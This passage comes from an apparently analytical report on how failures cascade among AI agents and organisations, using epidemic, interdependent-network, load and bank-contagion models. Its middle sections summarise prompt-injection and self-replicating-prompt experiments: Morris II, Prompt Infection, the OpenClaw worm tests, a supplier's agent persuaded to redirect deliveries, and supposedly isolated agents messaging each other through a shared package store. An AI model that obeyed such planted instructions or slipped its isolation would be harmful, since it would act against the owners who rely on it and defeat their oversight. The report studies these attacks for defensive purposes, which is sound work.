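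The resulting error is limited, however. In *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, Kenah and Robins (2006) corrected Newman's claim that the match is exact. They found that when infectious periods vary, the simple model still gives the right threshold and the right size for a large outbreak, but the wrong chance of having one. In the platform example, suppose a break-in at a platform has a 50% chance of opening the whole vault and otherwise opens nothing, instead of a separate 50% chance for each client. With 100 clients per platform, β is still 1.98, and a large outbreak still reaches about 75% of organisations. But the chance that a break-in at a random organisation causes a large outbreak falls from about 4% to 2%. Because large outbreaks are rarer, a long period without one is even weaker evidence that the network is safe.

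The evidence on the value of *q* is indirect and weak. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* reports that the 30% was itself double the previous year's 15%. These figures also include flaws in software that a vendor supplied, where nothing need have passed from one organisation to another, so the rise may not mean that failures now cross between organisations more often. Even a figure that excluded those flaws would not measure *q*. If a break-in at a vendor with 500 clients spreads to five of them, all five count as third-party breaches, but the transmission probability was only 1%.

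Researchers can also estimate β without measuring *q*. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) describes earlier work that fits models to the dates of cyber incidents. In one type, called a Hawkes process, each incident temporarily raises the chance of further ones. The branching ratio is the average number of incidents that each one sets off, and estimating it requires no map of the links. But incidents also cluster when many firms run the same flawed software, and dates alone can't easily separate this common cause from contagion.

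Attackers also choose where to start. In Powell's network, about 1.5% of machines stood out as good places to spread from, so an intruder who got in at random would have that chance of landing on one. A phishing email would raise the chance to about 3%, because all of these machines were workstations. An attacker who knows the network can aim for one of them directly. In the platform example, the figures were 4% when starting from a random organisation and 79% when starting from a platform.

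The epidemic model can also overestimate how far a compromise spreads, because attackers may not use every credential they steal. A disease can spread at every contact, but a thief who wants one company's customer list may stop after finding it. People also have limited time to try thousands of stolen tokens. Automation would remove much of that limit, so the model probably fits automated attacks better than those of a careful human spy.

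### Are agents just one more integration?

Companies have connected outside software to their systems for years, and an agent is one more integration, using the same kind of token as a calendar app. The threshold formula has no term for artificial intelligence, so agents can make cascades more likely only by changing the number of links, the way links concentrate on hubs, or the transmission probabilities.

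Ordinary applications can have broad access too, which is a strong reason to doubt that permissions make agents more dangerous. Longo and colleagues found Microsoft 365 applications that could read and change directories, calendars, chats and files across a whole organisation, with no clear need for this access in their stated purpose. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that excess permissions are also widespread in "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. Neither study compares agents with other software, so they don't show that agents are worse.

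*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that agents usually reuse ordinary OAuth tokens, whose scopes cover types of action rather than the particular task. If a user asks an agent to pay $100 and the policy allows up to $500 per payment, the policy doesn't stop the agent from paying $499. Conventional payment software with the same token could do this too, but it normally makes only the payments its programmers wrote code for. An agent decides what to do as it goes along, so it is more likely to take actions that the token allows but the task doesn't require.

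Agents also tend to collect permissions in one place. Otsuka and colleagues note that once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can use every tool on that server without a further check, and someone who breaks into the server gets the combined permissions of all the tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, adds that permissions build up over time, because new features require more access and nobody removes the old access when a feature is dropped. Both works describe possible failures without measuring how often they happen. But combined permissions plausibly raise *q*, because one successful attack gives the intruder several ways into the next organisation.

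Much of the evidence on the number of links consists of practitioners' worries. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), one practitioner describes a company's agent dealing with a third party's agent, which may in turn have access to a fourth or fifth party that nobody authorised. Another, who works in healthcare, fears that a shared agent could expose patient records, much as the finance chief's agent could reveal salaries.

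In at least one case, agents have also made links for themselves. Russo cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. We can't tell from one incident how common this is, but it means that a list of approved connections may be incomplete for agents in a way that it wouldn't be for ordinary software, such as a calendar app.

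Concentration could matter more than any of this. In the earlier network, where each organisation uses 5 platforms with 20 clients each, β is 0.38. If every organisation adds one more ordinary vendor of the same size, β rises to 0.475, and the sceptic is right that little has changed. If the added integration is instead an agent platform with 1,000 clients, and the transmission probabilities stay the same, β rises to about 1.7. (This figure allows for each organisation having only one agent platform, so a compromise that arrives through it can't spread onward through another.) A payroll company with 1,000 clients would have the same effect, so the risk comes from the platform's size and not from AI as such. It is an open question whether agent platforms are larger than the vendors that firms already use.

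Agents differ from conventional integrations most clearly in how an attacker gets in. To take over a conventional integration, an attacker generally needs a flaw in its code or a stolen key. With an agent, a stranger's text in an email or web page may be enough. If this raised the chance of getting from a client into a platform from 1% to 3%, β in the 20-client network would rise from 0.38 to 1.14 with no new links. That increase is far from certain, because misleading one client's agent gives the attacker only that client's access. To reach the platform's other clients, the attacker's text would have to reach their agents too, perhaps through a shared memory or a message from one agent to another.

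## How harmful instructions and errors pass between agents

An attacker who controls a buyer's agent can influence a supplier without credentials for the supplier's systems. Suppose the buyer's agent tells the supplier's agent that the next delivery should go to a different warehouse. The supplier's agent has permission to change delivery addresses, so it makes the change. Nagaraj and Lee describe such a receiving agent as persuaded rather than broken. The agent uses its own valid credential, so the supplier's log shows a routine update by an authorised agent.

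This second route needs its own network, in which two agents are linked if one can place text where the other will read it. The text may travel in a direct message, a shared document, a group chat or a stored memory. It may also travel through a channel that nobody approved, as it did between the supposedly isolated agents in July 2026.

### Deliberate instructions and honest errors

Harmful text passed between agents may be an instruction an attacker wrote to make the receiving agent do something, or an honest error that the next agent accepts as fact. For example, a bookkeeping agent might misread a scan and report that a builder has paid £8,000 when it has paid £800. The supplier's agent then releases the builder's next order, and the supplier's forecasting agent raises its sales estimate, each doing its normal job with false information.

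*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors spread when agents use each other's output as premises, repetition makes a claim look well supported, and systems store unchecked claims and reuse them. Correcting the bookkeeping agent would not correct the sales estimate, just as undoing the first change did not repair the software in Russo's billing example.

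Harmful instructions and errors need different defences. An agent that obeys only its owner will ignore a stranger's instructions, but it can still accept a stranger's mistake because it looks like ordinary information. Attackers can exploit this by planting false information for the agent to act on, as with the warehouse.

### How the two routes add up

Theorem 2.21 in Nagaraj and Lee's paper combines messages with credentials. Each agent has *c* credential links on average, and each link transmits failure with probability *q*, as before. Each agent can also address *c′* others on average, and *p* is the chance that a receiving agent accepts a harmful message and acts on it. The branching ratio is then

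β = *cq* + *c′p*.

In a population of *K* agents, a given pair has a transmitting credential link with probability *cq*/*K* and a transmitting message link with probability *c′p*/*K*. The probability of at least one is the sum of these minus their product. The product has *K*² in its denominator, so it becomes negligible as the population grows. The two networks together therefore behave like one random network with *cq* + *c′p* transmitting links per agent, and the earlier equation for the size of a large outbreak still applies.

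Suppose, for illustration, that *cq* is 0.8 and *c′p* is 0.4. The average cascade would reach 5 agents through credentials alone and 1.7 through messages alone. With both, β is 1.2, which is above the threshold, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. A security team that measured only the credential network would find 0.8, which is below the threshold, and see no reason to worry.

The theorem assumes that a persuaded agent spreads failure by both routes, as if the attacker had broken into it. If the agent can pass on only the message, the effects of the two routes no longer add together. Whether the cascade crosses the threshold then depends on the larger of *cq* and *c′p*, and the example stays below it. The cascade therefore dies out, although messages raise the average number of failed agents after a break-in at one agent from 5 to 8.3.

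Nagaraj and Lee think the first version usually fits agents in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often to write something that other agents read. The second version seems more plausible between firms in a case like the warehouse, because changing an address doesn't give the attacker any of the supplier's credentials. The first version would fit better if the message got the supplier's agent to reveal a password.

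The theorem also treats the two networks as independent, although the paper acknowledges that agents that share tools often talk to each other. When two agents are linked in both networks, a failure passing along one link will sometimes reach an agent that has already failed through the other, so the sum overstates β. If agents had four neighbours on average, and the same ones in both networks, with *q* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.1, β would be 4 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.12 instead of 1.2.

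Isolating systems and protecting credentials reduce *c* and *q*, but messages can still cross between agents if only the credential network is divided. Nagaraj and Lee suggest reducing *p* by ensuring that an agent can tell its owner's instructions from text that came through another agent, and by never giving another agent's request the owner's authority. A blunter option is to reduce *c′* by limiting which agents can contact each other.

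### Feedback between two kinds of agent

A single average can hide trouble when agents differ. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through an example with two classes. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. The other agents are more isolated, but they read some of what the networked agents produce, and some of their output goes back. The values are synthetic, so they show only how the arithmetic works:

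| Each compromised agent of this class | New networked agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The cascade grows across the two classes even though each looks safe on its own, with 0.75 and 0.45 both below 1. Spread among networked agents turns one compromised agent into a total of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, including the first. Those four compromise 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, and spread among isolated agents raises that to 1.6/(1 − 0.45) = 2.9. These in turn compromise 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents, so each round trip turns one networked agent into 1.6. The growth factor per step settles at 1.092, the largest eigenvalue of the table read as a matrix.

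Matsuoka then adds controls such as isolating messages, quarantining incoming files and removing compromised agents faster. Matsuoka assumes these lower the four values to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which reduces the growth factor to 0.381. The earlier values were also assumptions, so the drop is not evidence of how well such controls work.

By this arithmetic, organisations that test only their own agents can miss a compromise that grows by passing between organisations. If the two classes were two firms, one would measure 0.75 and the other 0.45, and each could truthfully report that a compromise dies out among its own agents. Either firm could solve the problem for both by cutting just one of the two cross-class values by about 38%, which would bring the growth factor down to 1.

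### Early experiments with self-replicating prompts

Experiments are needed to find out how large *p* is in practice, and the first ones date from 2024. Morris II, a test on simplified email assistants, showed that harmful text in one email could get an assistant to copy that text into the emails it wrote, which carried it to the next assistant. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that this spread stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

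Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) found that harmful text worked better in most settings when it copied itself from agent to agent. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the self-copying text spread faster when all the agents shared one message history than when each saw only some of the messages. In decentralised networks, it spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, as in an epidemic. Labelling each message with its origin reduced the spread significantly when combined with other defences.

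Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, formally defined *p* for each pair of agents as the chance that the receiver fails to reject a harmful input. But they said it was an open question how the new protocols for communication between agents would hold up.

### Error cascades in small teams

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, provide the most detailed measurements. They used six popular software frameworks to build teams of three or four agents, arranged in a chain, a star around a coordinator, or a mesh where every agent read everything. To imitate an honest error, they gave one agent an outdated notice about where to find some data. They counted an agent as affected if it stated the error or relied on it, but not if it rejected the error. In five of the six teams, every agent was affected.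 In the sixth, a chain, an average of 89% of agents were affected. Agents assigned to review the work did not reliably stop the error.

In the star-shaped teams, an error that started at the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that started at a worker reached an average of 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In a team of four, both averages are less than one agent, so the error often did not appear even in that worker's own output. The coordinator may not have given the worker a turn, in which case the gap is weaker evidence about hubs than it seems.

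This experiment probably overstates how easily an honest error spreads, because Xie and colleagues planted the error in an agent's own instructions, which the agent has good reason to trust. In a second experiment, they put a false claim in an ordinary message. When the message stated the claim plainly, it rarely affected the team's final result, except in one framework on maths problems, where it affected 47% of runs. When the message added a false appeal to authority or security, the claim corrupted between 77% and 100% of runs in five frameworks and between 32% and 52% in the sixth.

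So *p* can be close to 0 for an honest mistake and close to 1 for a crafted message with the same content. Nagaraj and Lee cite a trading experiment that hints at the same weakness. After the experimenters swapped the colours that marked good and bad news, about a quarter of the agents' decisions were outright errors, although the stated probabilities had not changed. On this evidence, an honest mistake in a message is much less dangerous than an attacker's version of it, unless the mistake gets into something the next agent treats as its own instructions.

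Xie and colleagues also estimated transmission directly, by giving one agent in a group of five a meaningless codeword and recording which agents repeated it. The estimated chance that one agent passed the codeword to another in a single round was 0.37 in a mesh, 0.67 in a star and 0.92 in a chain. The theorem's *p* covers the whole time that one agent can reach another, so these figures are not directly comparable with it. At 0.37 per round, the chance over five rounds is 0.90. An agent will also repeat a codeword more readily than it will do something harmful.

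Checking messages reduced the spread considerably. The researchers built a checker that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradicted ones to the sender for correction. They compared it with other defences, and the averages below cover three frameworks and three kinds of message:

| Defence | Runs with no false claim in the final result | Runs with a usable result and no false claim | Text processed per usable result (self-review = 1) |
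|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Claim checker, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 1.7 |
| Claim checker, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 4.5 |
| Guard that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 1.6 |

Blocking whole messages kept out many false claims but usually prevented the team from finishing its work. Having the checker flag claims without blocking them had almost no effect, with 3% of final results free of the false claim, compared with 2% when there was no checker.

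### Tests on deployed agent software

Zhang and colleagues tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on an isolated network. They ran 2,250 trials with five language models, three ways of delivering harmful instructions and three kinds of harmful action. In 63% of trials, an agent adopted the instructions, kept them and passed them on. The rate was 82% when the instructions arrived in an add-on skill. Results differed sharply between models, so the 63% is an average over the mix the researchers chose, not a typical value for any one agent.

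In further tests, the instructions passed through up to five agents in a row. They faded mainly because each agent lost part of the text when rewording it. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent's actions from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. None of the deployments that Zhang and colleagues observed had the necessary controls switched on.

If *p* really were 0.63, each agent would need to address only 1.6 others on average for messages alone to reach the threshold.

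Nagaraj and Lee doubt that a mix of different agent software would slow such an attack. A technical exploit targets one program, but a persuasive message may work on any agent that does the task it targets. Two experiments support them. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to Hermes Agent, which has a separate codebase and extra security features, and got similar infection rates. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) passed harmful text through three hops between different agent frameworks without adapting it to any of them. The text also moved from agents with few permissions to agents with more.

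Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks in controlled conditions, and they withheld most of their numbers while the developers worked on fixes. Their results therefore show that attacks can spread between different frameworks, but not how often this would happen. Their defence, which stops outside text from re-entering an agent's decisions through its saved files, blocked every attack they demonstrated.

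### From one operator's agents to many organisations

In each of these 2026 experiments, a single research team ran all the agents. Agents that work together on one task probably have a higher *p* than agents of separate firms. A coding agent in one of Xie and colleagues' chains has to rely on the design it receives, while a firm can set up its agent to doubt what a customer's agent writes. The firm's agent may also accept only fixed fields, such as a quantity and a date, which leave little room for persuasion. But a customer-service agent is meant to act on outsiders' requests, and its owner usually knows less about the sender than the operator of a team of agents knows about the agents in it.

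The OpenClaw tests are probably the most applicable to ordinary use, where the agents belong to different people, meet in group chats and install skills from the same marketplace. Someone else's OpenClaw agent with default settings should respond much as the researchers' copies did. The tests are a much poorer guide to a bank's payment agent, which may have narrow permissions and need a person to approve each transfer.

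None of the experiments measured *c′* between organisations. In a team of four, a false claim can reach everyone within a few messages. This is evidence of a high *p*, but it can't show whether a cascade would keep growing among thousands of firms. The Australian government report found that in mid-2026 firms rarely connected their agents to other firms' agents on purpose. If a firm's agent could address only 0.5 other firms' agents on average, even a *p* of 0.9 would give a *c′p* of 0.45, which is too low to sustain a cascade on its own. But if persuaded agents spread failure by both routes, it would be enough to push a credential network with a *cq* of 0.6 over the threshold.

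The successful defences may be harder to transfer to agents in separate organisations than the attacks. Xie and colleagues' checker sees every message and keeps a single record of confirmed claims, but nobody does this for a builder, a supplier and an accountant. The supplier can compare a claim with its own records, but it may be unable to trace the claim back through two other firms or warn everyone else who has relied on it. The sandbox is easier to transfer because each owner can switch it on alone.

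A fixed *p* also may not be the right model for claims that several firms repeat. Sharma and colleagues treat each message as a separate chance, so three compromised senders with a *p* of 0.2 each would succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. An agent that accepts a claim only after a second source repeats it would resist a false claim that starts at one firm, because few others would be repeating it yet, but it could quickly accept one that enters at many firms on the same day. For such agents, *cq* + *c′p* would overstate the first risk and understate the second.

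## How outages spread between dependent networks, and when connection helps

Outages can spread without any intruder or harmful message, as when a builder loses its bookings because its scheduling platform is offline. An extra link to a second platform may keep the builder working in an outage, whereas in the contagion model an extra link only adds a route for failure.

### Two networks that need each other

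The standard model of this problem comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). The example is a power grid whose stations need computers to control them, and a communication network whose computers need electricity. The two networks have the same number of nodes, and the links within each are random, with an average of *k* links per node. Every node has one partner in the other network and stops if that partner stops. A node also stops if it is cut off from the largest cluster in its own network, because in the model smaller clusters don't function.

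The cascade then goes like this:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers lose power.
2. The loss breaks the grid into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop, and so do their partners.
3. The communication network has now lost more computers, so it breaks up too. Computers outside its largest piece stop, along with the stations they control.
4. The grid has shrunk again, so steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing more breaks off.

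Let *r* be the share of nodes that survive the initial loss, and *W* the share still working at the end. In a single network with no partners, a node works if it survived and has at least one link to the working cluster. The chance that it has no such link is e^(−*kW*), so

*W* = *r*(1 − e^(−*kW*)).

In the coupled networks, the node's partner needs a link to the working cluster on its own side as well, so the same factor appears twice:

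*W* = *r*(1 − e^(−*kW*))².

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When *W* is small, 1 − e^(−*kW*) is roughly *kW*. In a single network the right-hand side is then about *rkW*, so a small cluster can sustain itself if *rk* is above 1, and the working share shrinks smoothly to zero as *r* falls to 1/*k*. In the coupled networks the right-hand side is about *rk*²*W*², which is less than *W* once *W* is small enough. A small working cluster therefore can't last, and the networks either keep a large one or lose everything. In Buldyrev and colleagues' solution, the threshold is *r* = 2.4554/*k*, where the working share is still 1.2564/*k*.

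Solving the two equations for four links per node gives:

| Nodes lost at the start | Share working, single network | Share working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network keeps a working cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes. The coupled networks collapse after losing about 39%, and up to that point they look only moderately worse than the single one. If they had two links per node instead of four, they would not work even with no failures, because the fraction of nodes that must survive, 2.4554/2, would be more than 1.

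Collapse sets in abruptly as the initial loss increases, but it can take many steps to unfold. If 40% of nodes fail at the start, the share still working falls to 53% after the first round of fragmentation and 30% after the eighth. Losses slow to about 1.5 percentage points per round during this period, so an observer could easily conclude that the worst was over. But the losses then grow again, and nothing is left after the fifteenth round. In their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman, Buldyrev and colleagues (2020) suggest intervening during the slow middle period, when a small amount of help might be enough to stop the cascade.

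### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Few real systems depend on each other completely. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of communication servers with emergency power supplies, which keep running when the local power station shuts down. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) extended the model so that only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on a node in the other. The collapse is still abrupt when that fraction is large, but when it is small the working cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, although failures still pass back and forth between the networks.

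To apply this to agents, let one network be the services that agent platforms run on, such as cloud computing, logins and data, and let the other be the platforms. Suppose that every platform needs a service, while only some services need a platform. With four links per node in both networks, Parshani and colleagues' equations give the following results:

| Dependence | Loss of services that leaves no working cluster of platforms | Type of collapse |
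|---|---|---|
| No service needs a platform | 60% | Gradual |
| About 21% of services need a platform | 54% | On the border between gradual and abrupt |
| Every service needs a platform | 39% | Abrupt |

The change in the type of collapse probably matters more than the change in the percentage. When a system declines gradually, its operators can see the damage and have time to react. When the collapse is abrupt, a loss of 38% looks survivable even though a loss of 39% is fatal.

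The 21% figure holds for large random networks with equal averages on both sides, so it isn't a safety limit for real systems. Valdez and colleagues describe networks whose nodes sit on a grid and link only to their neighbours, while their partners in the other network can be anywhere. In that case, any amount of dependence makes the collapse abrupt. Networks can also have ordinary links between them as well as dependence. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) found that with this mixture the working cluster can drop suddenly and then shrink gradually to zero, so a real collapse may be partly abrupt and partly gradual.

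### Why hubs stop helping

Hubs make contagion worse because an intruder who follows links soon reaches one, but they help a single network withstand random outages. Most random failures hit nodes with few links, and the hubs keep the remaining nodes connected. Havlin and colleagues note that in some very uneven networks, a large working cluster survives however many nodes fail at random.

Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for coupled networks. Among networks with an average of four links per node, those with more unevenly distributed links collapsed after smaller losses. One reason is that nodes in the model are paired across networks at random, so a hub with hundreds of links may depend on a node with only one and stop working when that node is cut off. The other is that keeping the average at four requires many nodes with one or two links to offset each hub, and those nodes are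 the easiest to disconnect.

An agent platform with 1,000 clients that relies on one small login provider would have the same weakness. Large platforms presumably don't choose their suppliers at random, which should reduce the effect. The result also depends on the measure used. Valdez and colleagues describe later work in which pairs of uneven networks were the most stable when measured by how reliably individual nodes stay in the working cluster.

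### How well the model fits organisations

Agent platforms depend on other companies. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) list cloud providers and inference services (which run a model and return its output) among the things an AI system needs. They warn that shared software and data can let failures spread along routes that don't appear on a map of physical connections.

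Failures can go back and forth only if the dependence also runs the other way. Suppose a cloud company's engineers use an agent to find faults, and the agent runs on that company's cloud. When the cloud fails, the agent stops too, and the engineers take longer to repair the cloud. For an ordinary client the loop is much weaker. If a dentist's login system fails, the platform can't work for the dentist, but its other clients are unaffected. The feedback in Buldyrev's model therefore seems plausible for the few companies that supply services to everyone, but not for most firms that use agents.

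The rule about the largest cluster fits even less well. A builder needs its scheduling platform, its supplier and its accountant, but it can keep working after losing contact with most of the economy. The model has this problem with power grids too. To illustrate the blackout of September 2003, Havlin and colleagues show the model running on a map of Italy's power and communication networks, where one station fails and more than half of the system eventually stops working. Ten years later, Valdez and colleagues (including Buldyrev and Havlin) wrote that the model can't be applied directly to power grids, because a grid doesn't need to stay in one piece. Splitting a grid into islands can even stop a cascade.

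They also report results for a looser rule, where a node keeps working in any cluster above some minimum size. When that minimum is small, the collapse tends to be gradual even though the networks still depend on each other. So the 39% shouldn't be used as an estimate for firms and platforms. An abrupt collapse is more of a concern in systems that are useful only when most members can reach each other, such as a network for payments between banks.

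The basic model also differs in giving each node its own partner, whereas hundreds of firms may share one platform. If that platform stops, they all lose it in the first step, without a cascade. The model therefore probably understates the initial damage when a shared platform fails and overstates how many rounds of failure follow.

Nodes in the model also stop immediately and never recover. Real firms can keep working for a while because they have stock, jobs already booked and deadlines that aren't immediate. If a booking agent is down for eight hours but the builder already knows where its electricians are going that day, the failure doesn't spread beyond the builder. An outage reaches a firm's customers only if it lasts longer than the firm can cope without the service.

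People can also take over when an agent fails. A firm whose staff can book meetings by phone is one of the independent nodes in Parshani and colleagues' version, even if it normally uses an agent for every booking. Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators of critical infrastructure have fallback procedures and ways to undo an agent's actions, but these only help if somebody can still do the work. If a firm moves its booking staff to other jobs and nobody has used the manual system for two years, the firm has become dependent without adding any links. Agents could increase dependence more in this way than through any change in the access graph, though the effect would be hard to measure from outside.

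### When links spread an overload

So far, links have kept nodes working only by holding a cluster together. They can also let one part of a system take over work from another. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand stand for load such as demand on a power grid:

1. Drop a grain on a random node.
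2. A node can hold one grain fewer than it has links. If it gets one more, it topples and sends a grain to each neighbour.
3. Some neighbours may now topple as well. Each grain has a small chance of disappearing when it moves, which stops the sand from building up forever.
4. When everything is stable, drop the next grain.

Each toppling causes about one more on average, because a node with four links has roughly a one in four chance of being full when a grain arrives, and it sends out four grains if it topples. This puts the branching ratio at the threshold of 1, so most cascades are small and a few are very large.

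Brummitt and colleagues joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network and some chance of a link to the other. They counted a cascade as large if it toppled more than half of one network. When they raised the chance of an outside link from 0.1% to about 7.5% (about 150 links between the networks), large cascades in a given network became 70% less frequent, and those that had also started there became 80% less frequent. Beyond that point, more links made large cascades more frequent again.

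A few links help because the other network usually absorbs the extra load instead of sending it back. More links make it easier for load to return and for cascades that start in the other network to spread across. In this model, each new link also lets the nodes at its ends hold more load, so there is more to spill when a cascade starts.

The best number of links depends on which cascades one wants to prevent. The same links that protected each network made the largest cascades across both somewhat bigger. Small cascades in each network also became more common with every added link, so an operator who worried mainly about small failures would prefer isolation. When the two networks had different capacities, their best levels of connection also differed. The network with three internal links per node did best with a 5% chance of an outside link, while the one with four did best at around 30%.

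Brummitt and colleagues found a similar pattern using data from two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. But they simulated sand on these grids, not electricity. A node that topples also works again immediately, so the model describes overloads better than lasting outages.

### When links share a loss

Banks that lend to each other face a similar choice. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models *n* banks that are identical except for who owes money to whom. Each bank must pay outside creditors, such as its depositors and staff, before it pays other banks. In a normal year, it has some money left after paying the outside creditors. If one bank suffers a loss, whatever it fails to repay becomes a loss for the banks that lent to it.

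Suppose there are ten banks with 5 million to spare each, and that they owe each other enough for losses to pass on in full. Nothing can be recovered by selling a failing bank's investments early. Working through the payments gives the number of banks that default:

| How the banks lend to each other | One bank loses 38 million | One bank loses 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
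| In a ring, where each bank lends only to the next | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

A bank that loses 38 million uses up its own 5 million and fails to repay 33 million. If nine banks share that shortfall equally, each loses 3.7 million and survives. In the ring, one bank takes all 33 million, fails, and passes 28 million to the next, and so on.

A loss of 60 million brings down all ten banks if they share it equally, because they have only 50 million to spare between them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in general that the turning point is *n* times the spare money per bank. The fully linked network is the safest of all for losses below that point, but for larger losses it is as fragile as the ring, and groups with weak ties to each other do better. If several banks suffer losses at once, the turning point for each loss is lower because they all draw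 on the same spare money, so two simultaneous losses of 30 million would be as bad as one of 60 million.

In the example, dividing the ten banks into two groups saves five of them but shifts more of the loss to the failed bank's outside creditors, who are its depositors and staff. They lose 35 million of the 60 million, compared with 10 million if all ten banks are linked.

The mathematics also depends on how banks default. A bank passes on no loss until its spare money runs out, and then it passes on everything it can't pay. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when firms pass on gains and losses in proportion, a ring is as stable as any other evenly linked network. An agent outage could resemble either case. If a slow platform makes every delivery an hour late, the harm to customers may be proportional to the delay. But if a supplier misses a customs deadline by ten minutes, its customer may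 get nothing that week.

### What agents can share

Links help in both of these models because they divide what spreads. A grain of sand that goes to one neighbour doesn't go to another, and when nine banks share a loss of 33 million, each loses about 3.7 million. Whether more connections make agents safer depends largely on whether what spreads can be divided in this way.

Work for AI models can be divided, so when one company fails, others can take over its requests. In an invented example, ten companies each receive 100 requests per second and can handle up to 130. If one fails and its requests spread evenly over the others, the remaining nine receive 111 each, which is within their capacity. If three fail, the other seven would receive 143 each and all be overloaded. In a market with only three such companies, a single failure would overload the other two, which would receive 150 each.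 As with the banks, the links help only while there is enough spare capacity.

Unlike the banks, a model provider can refuse the extra requests and continue to serve its existing customers. That keeps the failure from spreading, but it leaves the failed provider's customers without a service. A firm that plans to switch providers in an emergency may therefore need a contract that reserves capacity. An agent tested with only one model may also be hard to switch.

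Having more neighbours doesn't dilute the harm from stolen credentials or false messages, as it can dilute load or losses. A thief who copies a token to ten computers can use it on all ten, and a false delivery address is as harmful to the tenth agent that reads it as to the first. The results on shared load and shared losses therefore don't count against the contagion model or justify connecting agents more densely in general. They support particular links, such as a tested connection to a second provider with spare capacity. If that connection needs standing access to the firm's systems, it also adds a route for contagion, so its value depends on whether outages or break-ins are the bigger problem for that firm.

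### Recent outages

The largest recent outage was the failure of one shared service, Microsoft 365. It lasted just under 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026 and caused problems in at least 74 countries and territories, according to *Did AI break the internet this month?* (Hardy, 2026). Most users couldn't open their mailboxes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Teams and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, were also interrupted. An agent that reads mail and books meetings through Microsoft 365 could have done little that day, even if its own platform and model were running normally.

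*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic among the users affected. So the companies that make the leading AI models depend on a supplier that many of their own customers also use. An AI company whose staff lose their email for a day can usually keep its models online, so this shared dependence is far from evidence of the feedback in Buldyrev's model. When email stops for everyone at once, the first failure affects many organisations directly, rather than spreading through a long chain of them.

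Outages at several large systems in one month can look like a cascade even when no failure has passed between them. They can happen by coincidence, or because the operators are all rushing to install security fixes. The US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures on the Friday of the Microsoft outage, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had problems that month. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers caused them. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, also reports technical causes.

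Haranas attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. Keeping out intruders alone would not have prevented most of them. Haranas cites a survey by the Uptime Institute, a research firm, in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, puts the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million per hour. Neither figure shows how much of the harm spread to the customers of the firms that went down, which one would need to know to judge the size of a cascade.

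### What NotPetya did to customers

The best measurement of losses further down the chain comes from the NotPetya attack of 2017, before there were agents of this kind. Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian tax program. It spread by contagion from the Ukrainian branches of international companies to their worldwide networks and made their computers unusable. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, studied the resulting dependence failures among the victims' customers, most of which presumably never had the malware but couldn't get their goods shipped or their orders filled.

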